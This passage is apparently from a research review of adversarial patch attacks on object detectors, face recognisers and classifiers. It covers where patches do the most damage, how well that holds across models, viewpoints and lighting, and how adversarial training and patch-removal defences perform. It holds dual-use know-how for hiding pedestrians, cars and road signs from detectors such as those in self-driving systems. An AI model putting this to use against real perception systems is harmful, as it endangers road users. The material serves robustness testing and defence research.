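The heatmap method scored 1,390 in total and the consensus method 1,507. After Zhao and colleagues added grid-shaped patches and combined several patch sizes, the scores rose to 2,713 and 3,071. Both methods finish with the same kind of pattern optimisation, so the difference between their scores probably comes mostly from the choice of regions. This is reasonable evidence that location matters when the attacker knows the detectors.

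It is much weaker evidence that locations transfer. Zhao and colleagues define a total that covers only the two known detectors, and they give no separate results for the unseen ones. Their finish in the top seven of 1,701 teams suggests that their patches had some effect on the unseen detectors, but that effect could have come entirely from the patches' pattern rather than their location. They also didn't compare their locations with random ones. A direct test would choose regions using YOLOv4 alone, optimise new patterns there on Faster R-CNN, and compare them with patterns optimised in random regions.

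The two known detectors appear to have had different weak spots. The alterations for Faster R-CNN were too scattered to combine with the others until the researchers changed its loss to focus on boxes the detector had found in the clean image. They also noticed that the sensitive regions could move during an attack, so even a single detector may not have one fixed set of weak spots.

### Shared data and shared object parts

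Two detectors trained on the same photographs may learn to rely on the same features, such as a person's head or a car's wheels. A patch over such a feature should then harm both.

The best support for the idea that a good location carries over to other detectors comes from face recognition. In a study of location distributions, Wei and colleagues pasted the same sticker at every position on 100 faces and recorded where it fooled each of several models. Because the sticker never changed, differences in a model's results on the same face came from location. On every face, the regions where the sticker worked partly overlapped across models.

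They then attacked four other models at the same location their method had predicted for FaceNet. On FaceNet itself, the attack succeeded on 72.6% of 1,000 faces.

| Model | FaceNet's location, unchanged | Search starting from FaceNet's distribution | Older sticker search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 52.4% | 96.2% | 65.9% |
| SphereFace | 23.1% | 61.9% | 31.3% |
| CosFace | 17.5% | 65.5% | 61.6% |
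| ArcFace | 12.7% | 53.2% | 43.7% |

A single location transferred poorly to three of the four models, but FaceNet's distribution was a useful starting point for a search. Searches from there averaged 71 to 571 queries per face, compared with 801 to 2,950 for the older search. Some of that reduction may come from the improved search method. Wei and colleagues had no random-location baseline, so it isn't clear whether 12.7% on ArcFace is better than chance.

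Results on faces may also overstate how well locations transfer between detectors, because every face has the same layout and the researchers kept the sticker off the eyes, nose and mouth. The segmentation rule in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* beat random placement on all six classifiers of everyday photographs, but only by a few points. The damaging locations for such models may have little in common beyond being on the object.

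Targeting the features a model relies on may not help much. In classifier tests, *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found that placing a patch where the model's saliency was highest gave only a slight, statistically insignificant gain. Using the same placement rule in training and testing mattered more.

Detectors can also use different evidence to recognise the same object. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) uncovers an image piece by piece, choosing the pieces that contribute most to a detection. In one example, DETR and Faster R-CNN detected the same objects, but Faster R-CNN depended on pieces in particular regions, while DETR used less information and combined it more flexibly. A single example with clean images is only weak evidence of where a patch would do the most damage.

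### Receptive fields, attention and resizing

A location may not transfer between detectors whose receptive fields differ in size. Suppose a patch lies 150 pixels from a pedestrian. If detector A's receptive field is 400 pixels wide, it extends 200 pixels to either side, so the patch can change the features A computes on the pedestrian. If detector B's is 200 pixels wide, it extends only 100 pixels to either side, and the patch can harm B only indirectly, for example by causing false boxes. A patch on the pedestrian would fall within both receptive fields.

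*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) provides the best evidence on this from detectors. Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked seven models that locate objects in three dimensions for self-driving cars. Six combine camera images with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the seventh uses only cameras. The researchers had white-box access and changed only the camera images.

One patch, measuring 2 by 2.5 metres, lay on the road 7 metres ahead of the car and was optimised to hide everything nearby. In a different scene, a 1 by 1 metre patch on the back of a vehicle was optimised to hide that vehicle.

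| Model | Fall in mAP, patch on the road | Fall in the vehicle's score, patch on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 57% | 76% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 38% | 69% |
| The other five | Almost none | 76% to 90% |

The road location was therefore very damaging for two models and nearly harmless for five, even though the patch there was five times as large as the one on the vehicle, which worked on all seven. The two columns measure different things in different scenes. In a smaller experiment without that problem, Cheng and colleagues put a 50-by-50-pixel patch on the road and then on pedestrians in the same image, with the same objective, and optimised a new pattern each time. BEVFusion-PKU missed objects with the patch in either place, but DeepInteraction, another of the models, was affected only when the patch was on the pedestrians.

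Shared training data is not enough for locations to transfer. All seven models came from the leaderboard for one driving dataset, nuScenes, yet the road patch affected only some of them. The unaffected models included a camera-only one, so LiDAR alone cannot explain the difference.

Cheng and colleagues trace the difference to the backbone, the part of the network that first extracts features from the image. The two models that were vulnerable to the road patch use a transformer backbone, while at least four of the others use the convolutional ResNet. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet backbone, its sensitive regions shrank towards the objects. All seven models use attention in the later layers that output the boxes, so attention in those layers evidently did not by itself make the road location dangerous.

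Lee and Kolter's attack on YOLOv3 showed that a detector with a convolutional backbone can still be vulnerable to distant patches. It is safer to infer that locations transfer more easily from a detector with short reach to one with long reach than the other way round. A tester who can search on only one detector should probably choose the one with the shorter reach, or restrict the search to places on the objects.

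Input resizing can change the effective distance too. Suppose a patch is 300 pixels from a pedestrian in a photograph 1,920 pixels wide. If one detector shrinks the photograph to 640 pixels wide and another to 1,280, the gap becomes 100 pixels in the first and 200 in the second. If both have receptive fields 300 pixels wide, which reach 150 pixels to each side, the patch can directly affect only the first detector. The patch is also twice as wide in pixels in the second detector, and its pattern lines up differently with the network's grid.

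The published evidence on resolution is about patch patterns, not locations. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that patches trained on low-resolution images usually do poorly in high-resolution driving scenes. The scenes also differ, so resolution may not be the only cause. Pasting the patch into the original photograph, before either detector resizes it, keeps the location the same in a transfer test.

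### What recent studies leave untested

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have taken the worst-case locations found on one general object detector and tested them on others. Recent transfer studies test the patch's pattern, not its location. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests patterns across versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tests them on 21 recent YOLO models. MohajerAnsari and colleagues searched for locations on three detectors, but ran a separate search for each.

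The closest recent experiment is on robots. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tested the same patches at four places against five policies, programs that choose a robot's actions from what its cameras see. For every policy, placing the patch with an object did more damage than placing it at any of three fixed positions on the table. The robots' success rate was 24.5 to 44.5 percentage points lower than with the patch at the most damaging table position. However, the study did not optimise the patches again after moving them. If they were originally optimised for the object placement, part of the difference may come from the move, as in *TAPDreamer*.

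The missing experiment would take fairly little compute for detectors. A tester could optimise one pattern on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and YOLOS together, at random positions, so that it favoured no detector or location. Running the 500-scene sweep proposed earlier with this pattern would take about five and a half hours for all three detectors. For each image, the tester would then check how much damage the patch does to the other two detectors at one detector's worst location, and compare that with their average and worst-case damage. Optimising new patterns at those locations on a small sample of images would show whether the result depends on the shared pattern.

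## Whether a good location survives changes of view and light

A location search usually works on fixed photographs. When the camera moves, the object turns or the light changes, the patch looks different in the image, and a location that was very damaging in one frame may be harmless in the next. Evidence on this problem comes from simulated views, photographs of real road signs with simulated patches, and a few trials with printed patches or screens. Most of these studies test whether a pattern keeps working under such changes, and few compare locations.

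### What moving the camera does to a location

A patch on a car door moves around the image as the camera moves, unlike a patch on the camera lens. The door patch stays in the same place on the car, but its apparent size and shape change, and it disappears from view when the door faces away from the camera. A tester who finds a damaging location in one photograph therefore has to convert its pixel coordinates into a point on the object or in the scene before testing it from another viewpoint.

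The apparent width of a flat patch is roughly:

width in pixels = f × W × cos θ / Z

Here W is the patch's real width, Z is its distance from the camera, θ is the angle by which it is turned sideways, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The height follows the same rule without the cosine. For a square patch 25 cm wide and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the formula gives these sizes:

| Distance | Angle | Size in the image | Area |
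|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Facing the camera | 25 × 25 pixels | 625 pixels |
| 20 m | Facing the camera | 12.5 × 12.5 pixels | 156 pixels |
| 10 m | Turned by 60° | 12.5 × 25 pixels | 313 pixels |
| 20 m | Turned by 60° | 6.3 × 12.5 pixels | 78 pixels |

Turning the patch by 60° removes half its pixels, and doubling the distance removes three quarters. If the tester optimised the pattern at 64 by 64 pixels, each pixel in the last row blends about 50 original pixels, so most of the pattern's fine detail is lost.

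Moving the camera farther away, like shrinking the image, reduces the gap in pixels between the patch and the object. If a patch one metre to the side of a pedestrian is 100 pixels away from them in the image at 10 metres, it is 50 pixels away at 20 metres. A detector whose receptive field extends 75 pixels to each side could respond to the patch only at 20 metres, where the patch covers a quarter as many pixels. The damage could therefore rise or fall as the camera moves away.

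A patch in the scene but not on the object also drifts relative to the object as the camera moves. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres from the camera and a poster hangs on a wall 5 metres behind them. If the camera moves 2 metres sideways, the pedestrian shifts by 200 pixels and the poster by 133, so the gap between them changes by 67 pixels. A location that was beside the pedestrian's head in the first frame may be well away from it in the second. A patch on the object drifts much less.

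### How far a patch can turn

The most systematic test of viewing angle used an image classifier, ResNet-50. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, simulated a flat patch in front of a camera and optimised patterns to produce 15 different labels. They varied one thing at a time while optimising, such as the patch's sideways angle, and then tested the pattern over a wider range. To summarise the results, they defined the mean attack success over transformations:

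mAST = (1/|C|) Σ<sub>c</sub> [1/(β − α)] ∫<sub>α</sub><sup>β</sup> S<sub>c</sub>(φ) dφ

Here φ is the quantity that varies, α and β are the ends of the tested range, and S<sub>c</sub>(φ) is the success rate of the pattern for label c at φ. The measure is the average success rate over the range and over the set of labels C, so a pattern that always works scores 1.

The table gives the scores for the five labels that were easiest to produce.

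| What varied | Score when optimised without variation | Score when optimised over the widest range |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways angle | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Rotation within the patch's own plane | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Distance | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Varying the view during optimisation helped in all three cases, but much less for the sideways angle. Success fell steeply at about 60° and was almost always zero by 70°, even when the optimisation had included angles up to 60°. Lennon and colleagues attribute this limit to foreshortening, the apparent narrowing of the patch as it turns away. The tests covered 90° to either side, so a pattern that worked perfectly up to 60° and never beyond it would score only 0.67, which makes 0.67 a fairer comparison for the score of 0.52 than a perfect 1.

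Rotation within the plane has no such limit because the whole patch stays visible. But patterns optimised to work at every rotation often did less well upright than patterns optimised only for the upright position. The five hardest labels never scored above 0.20 in these tests, so the range of views matters little if the pattern is already weak.

Lennon and colleagues put the patch at random positions in the image during both optimisation and testing. Their scores therefore average over locations and cannot show whether some locations tolerate a change of view better than others. A tester could find out by computing the same measure separately for each location.

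Schack and colleagues also rotated a printed copy of their YOLOv3 patch in front of a camera and repeated the rotations digitally. In both settings, the patch still worked when tilted or turned sideways by up to 40°, but stopped working when rotated by more than 20° in its own plane. The classifier patterns, which were optimised over a full circle, tolerated much more in-plane rotation, most likely because the YOLOv3 patch was optimised over a narrower range. Wei, Yu and Huang's infrared patch also lost some of its success within 30°.

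The range of viewing angles at which a patch works affects where to place it on an object. If a flat patch works up to 60° to either side, it works against cameras within a 120° arc, so covering every direction around the object takes at least three patches facing different ways. If the limit is 40°, it takes at least five.

### Several locations on one car

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached flat screens to a parked car, displayed adversarial patterns on them, and filmed the car from 4 metres away while moving around it. They counted the attack as successful in every video frame where YOLOv2 did not report a "car", even if it reported a "truck" instead.

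In tests by Hoory and colleagues, the attack succeeded in 43.4% of frames with one screen on the back of the car and in 74% with a second screen on the left side. The second screen added patch area as well as a new location, and they did not test two screens on the back, so the 31-point gain cannot be attributed to location alone. Better visibility probably explains much of the gain, because in another of their trials the attack almost always failed at wide angles, once the sides of the car came into view.

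They then used a separate pattern for each part of the camera's path, switching patterns by hand as the camera moved. A real attack would need a sensor to locate the camera. The table shows the best result among three objectives for optimising the pattern.

| Camera path | One pattern per screen | Two patterns | Three patterns | Four patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the back, 45° | 74% | 81% | 64% | 52% |
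| Along the left side | 90% | 12% | not tested | not tested |

Switching patterns helped slightly at the back and ruined the attack at the side. A pattern for a narrower range of views should be at least as good in that range, so the drop probably comes from the optimisation. As Hoory and colleagues divided the path more finely, they had fewer video frames for training each pattern. Results were erratic even without switching. On the left side, a single pattern succeeded in 0%, 9.5% or 90% of frames depending only on the objective. Choosing the best objective after seeing the test results makes the attack look more reliable than it was.

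Combining the best settings for the back and the side gave 80% over a quarter circle, though the study reports no control with blank screens. Outdoors at noon on a sunny day, the same attack succeeded in at most 23.2% of frames, which Hoory and colleagues attribute to the brightness and the reflections on the screens. The patterns succeeded in at most 13.8% of frames against YOLOv3 and did not transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. The screens were in the same places in these tests, so good visibility is not enough to make a location damaging.

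### Light on real road signs

Filming every location from every angle and in every light would take too long, so some researchers render the patch into real photographs. In *REAP*, Hingun, Li and colleagues (2022) built the largest benchmark of this kind, with 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs. An algorithm finds four reference points on the outline of each sign, such as the corners of a rectangle, and computes how a flat patch on the sign would look from the camera's position. Triangular signs have only three usable points, so the algorithm uses a simpler approximation for them. The researchers checked every sign by hand and corrected the errors.

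To match the light, they adjust every pixel value of the patch with two numbers:

relit value = α × original value + β

In the 2022 version, β is the 10th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If the 90th percentile is 0.6 and the 10th is 0.1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. A black pixel in the pattern becomes dark grey (0.1), a white one becomes mid-grey (0.6), and the pattern loses half its contrast.

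A 2023 revision tested the detectors Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLOF and the transformer DINO. The attacker optimised one pattern for each type of sign to make the detector miss or misclassify those signs. A patch about 25 cm wide raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points. The patch did more damage on a simplified version of the benchmark, which groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. There the attack succeeded on 39.2% of signs against Faster R-CNN, 38.9% against YOLOF and 28.0% against DINO, averaged over the classes.

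Hingun and colleagues compared these results with a simpler test common in earlier work. For this test, they pasted a drawing of a sign, with the patch on it, at a random place in a photograph and rotated it by up to 15°.

| Detector | Success on drawn signs | Success on real signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |

The simple test overstated the success rate on YOLOF by 49.7 percentage points, and the largest gap for a detector with adversarial training was 60.7 points. The test was also a poor guide to which signs were vulnerable. On Faster R-CNN, the attack succeeded on almost every drawn circle and every drawn small rectangle, but on only 26.2% of real circular signs and 62.0% of real small rectangular signs. Changing the range of rotations in the simple test could shift the success rate for a type of sign by 20 to 40 points.

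Light explains part of the gap. In the 2022 version, which used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, the researchers removed the two adjustments in turn.

| Test | Success on Faster R-CNN | Success on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real signs, full rendering | 24.7% | 44.4% |
| Real signs, no perspective | 24.7% | 46.0% |
| Real signs, no relighting | 36.5% | 52.0% |
| Drawn signs | 49.6% | 72.2% |

Removing the perspective made almost no difference. Removing the relighting raised success by 12 points on Faster R-CNN, about half of the gap, and by 8 points on YOLOv5, about a quarter of the gap. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between drawn and real signs, perhaps the many small, distant or partly hidden signs in street photographs.

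Hingun and colleagues say in their introduction that the position of the patch and the lighting are the two most important factors. None of their experiments moves the patch to a different place on the sign, so they have no measurements to support the claim about position. Their benchmark would be well suited to such a test, because the same rendering could put the patch at every allowed place on every sign.

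The results show how much a patch's effect depends on the object it sits on. The rectangular signs come in three sizes, and the same patch covers a very different share of each.

| Sign | Share of the sign covered | Success on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62.0% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 34.0% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 10.2% |

The three groups also differ in what is printed on the signs, so size may not explain the whole trend.

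Knowing the exact view in advance helps the attacker. In the 2022 version, optimising a separate pattern for each photograph raised success on Faster R-CNN from 24.7% to 35.2%, even with a fifth as many optimisation steps. Adversarial training lowered success by more than that. On the simplified benchmark, the strongest attack tested succeeded on 41.2% of signs against the ordinary Faster R-CNN, but on only 5.1% and 8.4% against two adversarially trained versions. For YOLOF, the figure fell from 48.0% to 17.7%.

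A linear adjustment cannot reproduce every effect of light. Schack and colleagues lit their indoor scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small neural network to imitate the effect digitally. With the patch present, YOLOv3 scored an mAP of 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the simulation exaggerated the damage. Under strong white light, the printed patch stopped working once the camera image was overexposed, while the digital patch worked at every brightness.

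Light can change which location is best. If one side of a car is in direct sun and the other is in shade, a pattern that is overexposed on the sunny side could still work on the shaded one. By the afternoon, the shaded side may be the sunny one. None of these studies measured this effect.

### When printed patches fail

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report the clearest failure in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They used Lee and Kolter's method to make patches for four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of them fine-tuned on aerial or satellite images. On image files, a patch 320 pixels wide lowered the mAP of the version trained on low-altitude drone images from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern left it at 0.71. They then printed patches up to 1.2 metres wide, put them on a Jeep's roof and on the ground along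 its route, and filmed the Jeep from a drone in a desert. They found no frame in the 22 videos in which a patch worked.

The printed patches produced false detections in close-up phone photographs, and a patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the patches were not simply defective. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the change of scale caused the failure. Each pixel in one of their satellite datasets covers 30 cm of ground, so a digital patch 160 pixels wide would measure 48 metres, about 40 times the width of the printed one. In one of their examples, shrinking the digital patch to 89.5% of its size, equivalent to moving the camera from 100 metres away to 112, cancelled its effect.

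Most of the footage was shot from about 120 metres up. If the camera had a 70° field of view, a 1.2-metre patch would be about 14 pixels wide. The researchers simulated changes of scale for only one of their patterns, and only from half to double its original size, so even that pattern was not optimised to work at such a small size. The experiment is good evidence that a pattern can fail completely outside the conditions it was optimised for. It does little to show that aerial attacks cannot work, because Du and colleagues' roof patch did lower a detector's scores from above after it was optimised on images of the same street.

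If a patch fails on both the roof and the ground, a tester can't tell which location is better. Before comparing locations outdoors, the tester should confirm that the patch works in at least one of them at the intended distance.

Partial failure is more common. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares digital and printed versions of the same patches. YOLOv3's average confidence was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with a digital patch and 0.88 with a printed one. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93. The printed patches lowered confidence by only about a fifth as much as the digital ones on YOLOv3, and about a quarter as much on Faster R-CNN. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports consistently high success rates for printed patches in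 real scenes. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' small trial with a bottle had mixed results.

*APRICOT* covers the widest range of real settings. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places, choosing their own distances, angles and compositions. The patches were meant to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. A patch succeeded if the detector drew an overlapping box with a confidence above 0.30. The table shows the results for patches optimised and tested on Faster R-CNN.

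| Result | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Intended class, all patch sizes | 50% | 17% |
| Intended class, patches under 10% of the image | 7% | 15% |
| Any class, all patch sizes | 89% | 43% |
| Any class, patches under 10% of the image | 80% | 41% |

Most of the fall from 50% to 17% comes from the patches' smaller size rather than from printing. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones typically covered about 2%. Among patches under 10% of the image, the printed ones produced the intended class at least as often as the digital ones. Printing and real scenes did reduce detections of any class, from 80% to 41%.

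Viewing angle had a modest effect up to 45°. The detector reported the intended class in 21% of photographs taken nearly head-on and 16% of those taken at up to 45°. It reported that class in none of the nine taken at steeper angles, but still detected some object in seven of them, often a kite or an umbrella. This suggests that it was responding to a colourful shape rather than the adversarial pattern. Photographs of plain coloured cards would have tested this.

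Place, distance, angle and light changed together from one *APRICOT* photograph to the next, so the dataset cannot be used to isolate the effect of location. It also has no labels for the other objects in the scene, which a tester would need to check whether a patch hid something nearby.

### Choosing one location for many views

The method behind the *APRICOT* patches treats location as one more thing to average over, along with scale and rotation. To find a good location, the tester instead holds it fixed and maximises the average damage over the views, as described earlier, weighting each view by how often it occurs. An attacker who needs the patch to work from everywhere would look at the view in which it does least damage:

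maximise over ℓ in A and p: min<sub>v</sub> D<sub>v</sub>(ℓ, p)

Here D<sub>v</sub>(ℓ, p) is the damage that pattern p does at location ℓ in view v, where a view includes the camera position and the light.

The two objectives can choose different locations. The success rates below are invented, for three places where a patch might hide a car.

| Patch location | Seen from behind | Seen from the corner | Seen from the side | Average | Lowest |
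|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear of the car | 95% | 60% | 0% | **52%** | 0% |
| Side of the car | 0% | 55% | 90% | 48% | 0% |
| Ground near the corner | 40% | 45% | 40% | 42% | **40%** |

If the three camera positions are weighted equally, the rear has the highest average. If the camera is at the side 60% of the time and at each of the other two positions 20% of the time, the average is 31% for the rear, 65% for the side and 41% for the ground. The ground has the highest minimum because the camera can see that patch from all three positions.

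A safety tester may instead care about the single view in which the detector fails most, which in the table is the view from behind with the patch on the rear. This objective is suited to showing that a failure can happen, while the average is better for estimating how often it will happen. A report that gives only one "worst-case" figure should state which objective it used.

The minimum is hard to optimise because the view with the least damage can change at every step. A smoother version gives each view a weight proportional to exp(−D<sub>v</sub>/τ), where τ is a small constant. With τ = 0.2, damage of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three views gives weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%, so the view with the least damage mostly determines the optimiser's updates.

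If the range of views includes angles beyond about 70°, the results of Lennon and colleagues suggest that most flat patches will have a minimum near zero, so the objective will not distinguish between locations. Leaving out those angles is reasonable only if the camera cannot see the patch from them. If it can, the low minimum is a real result, and the attacker would need patches on several surfaces.

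#### Video and several cameras

In video, the order of missed frames matters as well as their number. Suppose a car approaches an object at 14 metres per second while its detector processes 20 frames per second. Over two seconds, a patch at one location hides the object in every other frame, and a patch at another location hides it in 20 consecutive frames. Both succeed in half of the frames. Software that links detections over time could easily fill in the first patch's single-frame gaps, but the second patch hides the object for one second, during which the car travels 14 metres. Testers should therefore report the longest run of missed frames for each location. The percentages from the car with screens do not include this.

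An object is harder to hide from several cameras than from one if the system accepts a detection from any of them. Suppose a patch fools each of two cameras 60% of the time. It fools both at once between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on how much the failures overlap. The tester has to record both cameras' outputs at the same moments to find the true figure. A patch location that only one camera can see won't hide the object unless the other camera misses the object for another reason.

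#### Testing locations across views

Simulation can narrow down the candidate locations quickly. Testing a finished pattern at 30 locations on an object, under 24 combinations of angle, distance and light, and against 100 background scenes takes 72,000 runs of the detector, or 12 minutes at 100 images per second. The pattern should be optimised equally over all the locations, as in a sweep of a single image, but also over all the views. The tester should then measure the chosen location's success on views and scenes not used to choose it.

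A physical check can then be small. The tester films the patch at the chosen location and at two or three random allowed locations, using the same camera path and light, and repeats each run with a plain patch. If the chosen location still does more damage than the random ones after accounting for the plain patch's effect, its advantage has survived the change from simulation to camera. Repeating the comparison at another time of day would show whether it also survives a change of light.

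## Training and testing defences against the worst location

A defence can move a model's weak spots instead of removing them. If engineers train a model to resist patches in one corner, that corner may become safe while the rest of the image stays vulnerable, and the model would still pass a test in the same corner. The best measurements of this effect come from classifiers of very small images. Researchers rarely search for the most damaging location when they test defended detectors.

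### Training at one location and at many

Rao and colleagues trained several classifiers that differed only in where the training patches went. Half of each training batch was clean, and the other half carried patches optimised in 25 steps against the current model. They then ran the fixed-location attack and the full four-direction search described earlier against every classifier. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier misclassified.

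| Patches in training | Traffic signs, fixed location | Traffic signs, full search | CIFAR-10, fixed location | CIFAR-10, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Random noise, random locations | 6.7% | 79.9% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Optimised, fixed location | 3.0% | 93.9% | 63.4% | 85.1% |
| Optimised, random locations | 3.4% | 16.4% | 51.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised, one-direction search | 3.1% | 10.4% | 40.4% | 62.8% |
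| Optimised, four-direction search | 3.3% | 10.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |

On traffic signs, training with the patch at a fixed location gave an error of 3.0% for patches at that location, close to the 2.1% on clean images. When the patch could move, the error was 93.9%, hardly better than with no defence. Training with harmless noise at random locations worked better, which suggests that varied locations mattered more on this dataset than strong patterns. *IPG* (2025) similarly warns that a model trained on patches at specific locations may resist only the patches it saw in training.

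On CIFAR-10, training against searched locations instead of random ones cut the error under full search from 63.3% to 45.1%. It also gave better protection at the fixed location than training only there. None of these methods raised the error on clean images by more than 0.4 percentage points. The training also protected against universal patches. In one CIFAR-10 test, such a patch caused 74.8% error on the undefended classifier and 9.1% on the one trained with four-direction search.

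A weaker attack would have shown little benefit from training at searched locations. When Rao and colleagues limited the full search to 50 steps and 3 restarts on CIFAR-10, the error was 25.7% for the classifier trained at random locations and 24.4% for the one trained at searched locations, a gap of 1.3 points. With the longer attack, the gap was 18 points.

In their maps of final patch locations, nearly every allowed location could cause an error on the undefended classifier, but only particular spots did so on the adversarially trained ones. A few random placements can miss these spots, so testing a defended model requires a more thorough location search than testing an undefended one.

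### Spending a training budget

Searching for locations takes computation that could go into optimising the pattern. Rao and colleagues therefore trained further models with 50 forward passes per attack, regardless of how they chose the location. The table combines both sets of results. The column of total passes also counts one backward pass per step.

| Location in training | Steps | Forward passes | Total passes | CIFAR-10 error, full search | Traffic-sign error, full search |
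|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 25 | 50 | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 100 | **35.7%** | 20.0% |
| One-direction search | 25 | 50 | 75 | 62.8% | **10.4%** |
| Four-direction search | 10 | 50 | 60 | 56.5% | 23.2% |
| Four-direction search | 25 | 125 | 150 | 45.1% | 10.6% |

At 50 forward passes, random locations did best on CIFAR-10, with an error of 35.7% against 56.5% for four-direction search. This comparison favours random locations, because the model trained with them had five times as many gradient steps and more passes in total. But random locations at 100 total passes also beat four-direction search at 150, so the result does not depend on how computation is counted.

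On traffic signs, one-direction search did best, even though it used fewer total passes than the 50-step random method. Doubling the steps at random locations did not help there and may have made the model slightly worse. Rao and colleagues trained one model per setting, so differences of a few points could come from chance.

A team with limited compute should start with random locations and increase the number of steps until the error under a strong attack stops falling. It can then try one-direction search. Four-direction search never clearly beat the best method that used less compute on either dataset. These classifiers process images 32 pixels wide with one object each, so the best way to divide the compute could be quite different for a detector.

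### Adversarial training for detectors

The cost of searching grows with the number of objects. *PBCAT* estimates that extending Rao and colleagues' method to a detector would take this many passes for each update of the model:

passes = n × k × (1 + t)

Here n is the number of objects, k the number of steps and t the number of locations tried per step. With 5 objects, 25 steps and 4 directions, the formula gives 625 passes. It assumes a separate search for each object. Moving all the patches at once would take fewer passes, but it would be harder to tell which move had helped.

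PBCAT puts a patch at a random location near the centre of about half of the objects' boxes, instead of searching for the worst location. A patch at the same place in every box could reveal the box's position, and the detector might learn to find the patch instead of the object. Random placement removes only part of this clue, because the patch's width is always 28% of the box's diagonal. PBCAT does not test fixed placement, so the extent of the problem is unknown.

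The gradient selection described earlier then keeps 32 of the 64 squares in each patch. The training patches change each pixel value by at most a quarter of its range, and faint noise also covers the whole image. One backward pass computes the gradients for both the detector and the patches. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD, an earlier method that uses only the faint noise.

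The main patch test used the attack by Thys and colleagues, who put the patch at the centre of each person. The table shows AP for people under that attack.

| Detector | Ordinary training | AdvOD | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| FCOS (one-stage) | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |

On clean images, PBCAT lowered the AP of Faster R-CNN only from 96.2 to 95.4. It also helped against adversarial clothing, which covers far more of the body than a patch. Against one such pattern, AP was 0.2 with ordinary training, 30.5 with AdvOD and 60.2 with PBCAT.

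The ablation suggests that choosing squares by gradient contributed little of the protection against patches. Training Faster R-CNN with patches alone gave an AP of 35.4, no better than ordinary training. Adding the faint noise raised it to 72.8, and choosing squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. Gradient selection helped much more against clothing, where it raised AP from 24.9 to 63.3 for one pattern. (The main results give 60.2 for the same setting.)

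All of these attacks put the pattern on the object, and none searched for the most damaging location. The results therefore do not show how PBCAT would perform against a patch beside a person or on a distant wall. Hingun and colleagues' tests of adversarially trained detectors on road signs have the same limitation.

### Finding and removing the patch

Another kind of defence finds the patch and blacks it out before the detector runs. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu and colleagues trained a segmentation network to mark a patch's pixels. They attacked this network during training with patches at random allowed locations. An attacker can still make the network miss part of a patch, so a second step fills in the missing area.

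If the patch is a square of known width, this step blacks out every square of that width that roughly matches the network's output. It covers the whole patch whenever:

wrongly marked pixels / pixels in the patch ≤ γ

For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and a γ of 0.37, the guarantee allows the network to get up to 3,700 pixels wrong. Errors anywhere in the image count towards this limit, so background clutter that looks like a patch can make the guarantee fail.

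In practice the defence does not know the patch's width, so it tries several widths, starting with γ at 0.1 and raising γ until some square matches. If the network marks only a 50 by 50 pixel square inside a 100 by 100 pixel patch, the smaller square matches at once, the search stops, and three quarters of the patch stays visible. The guarantee does not cover this case, because the network's errors exceed the limit for the true patch.

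Liu and colleagues tested the defence with Faster R-CNN on COCO, using patches 100 pixels wide that attacked both the detector and the defence. The mAP was 14.4 without the defence and 44.0 with it, compared with 49.0 on clean images. The segmentation network alone reached 18.7. Training it against attacks raised this to 40.5, and filling in the shape raised it to 44.0. In 138 photographs of printed patches from *APRICOT*, the defence reduced the number in which a patch produced its intended false object from 11 to 3.

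The digital tests used random locations. A search against the defence and detector together might find places where the segmentation network fails, such as a wall with a similar texture, even if the undefended detector is more vulnerable elsewhere. Removing every patch perfectly would still not make every location safe, because blacking out a patch on a pedestrian also hides part of the pedestrian. The plain-patch control would show how much of the remaining loss comes from this occlusion.

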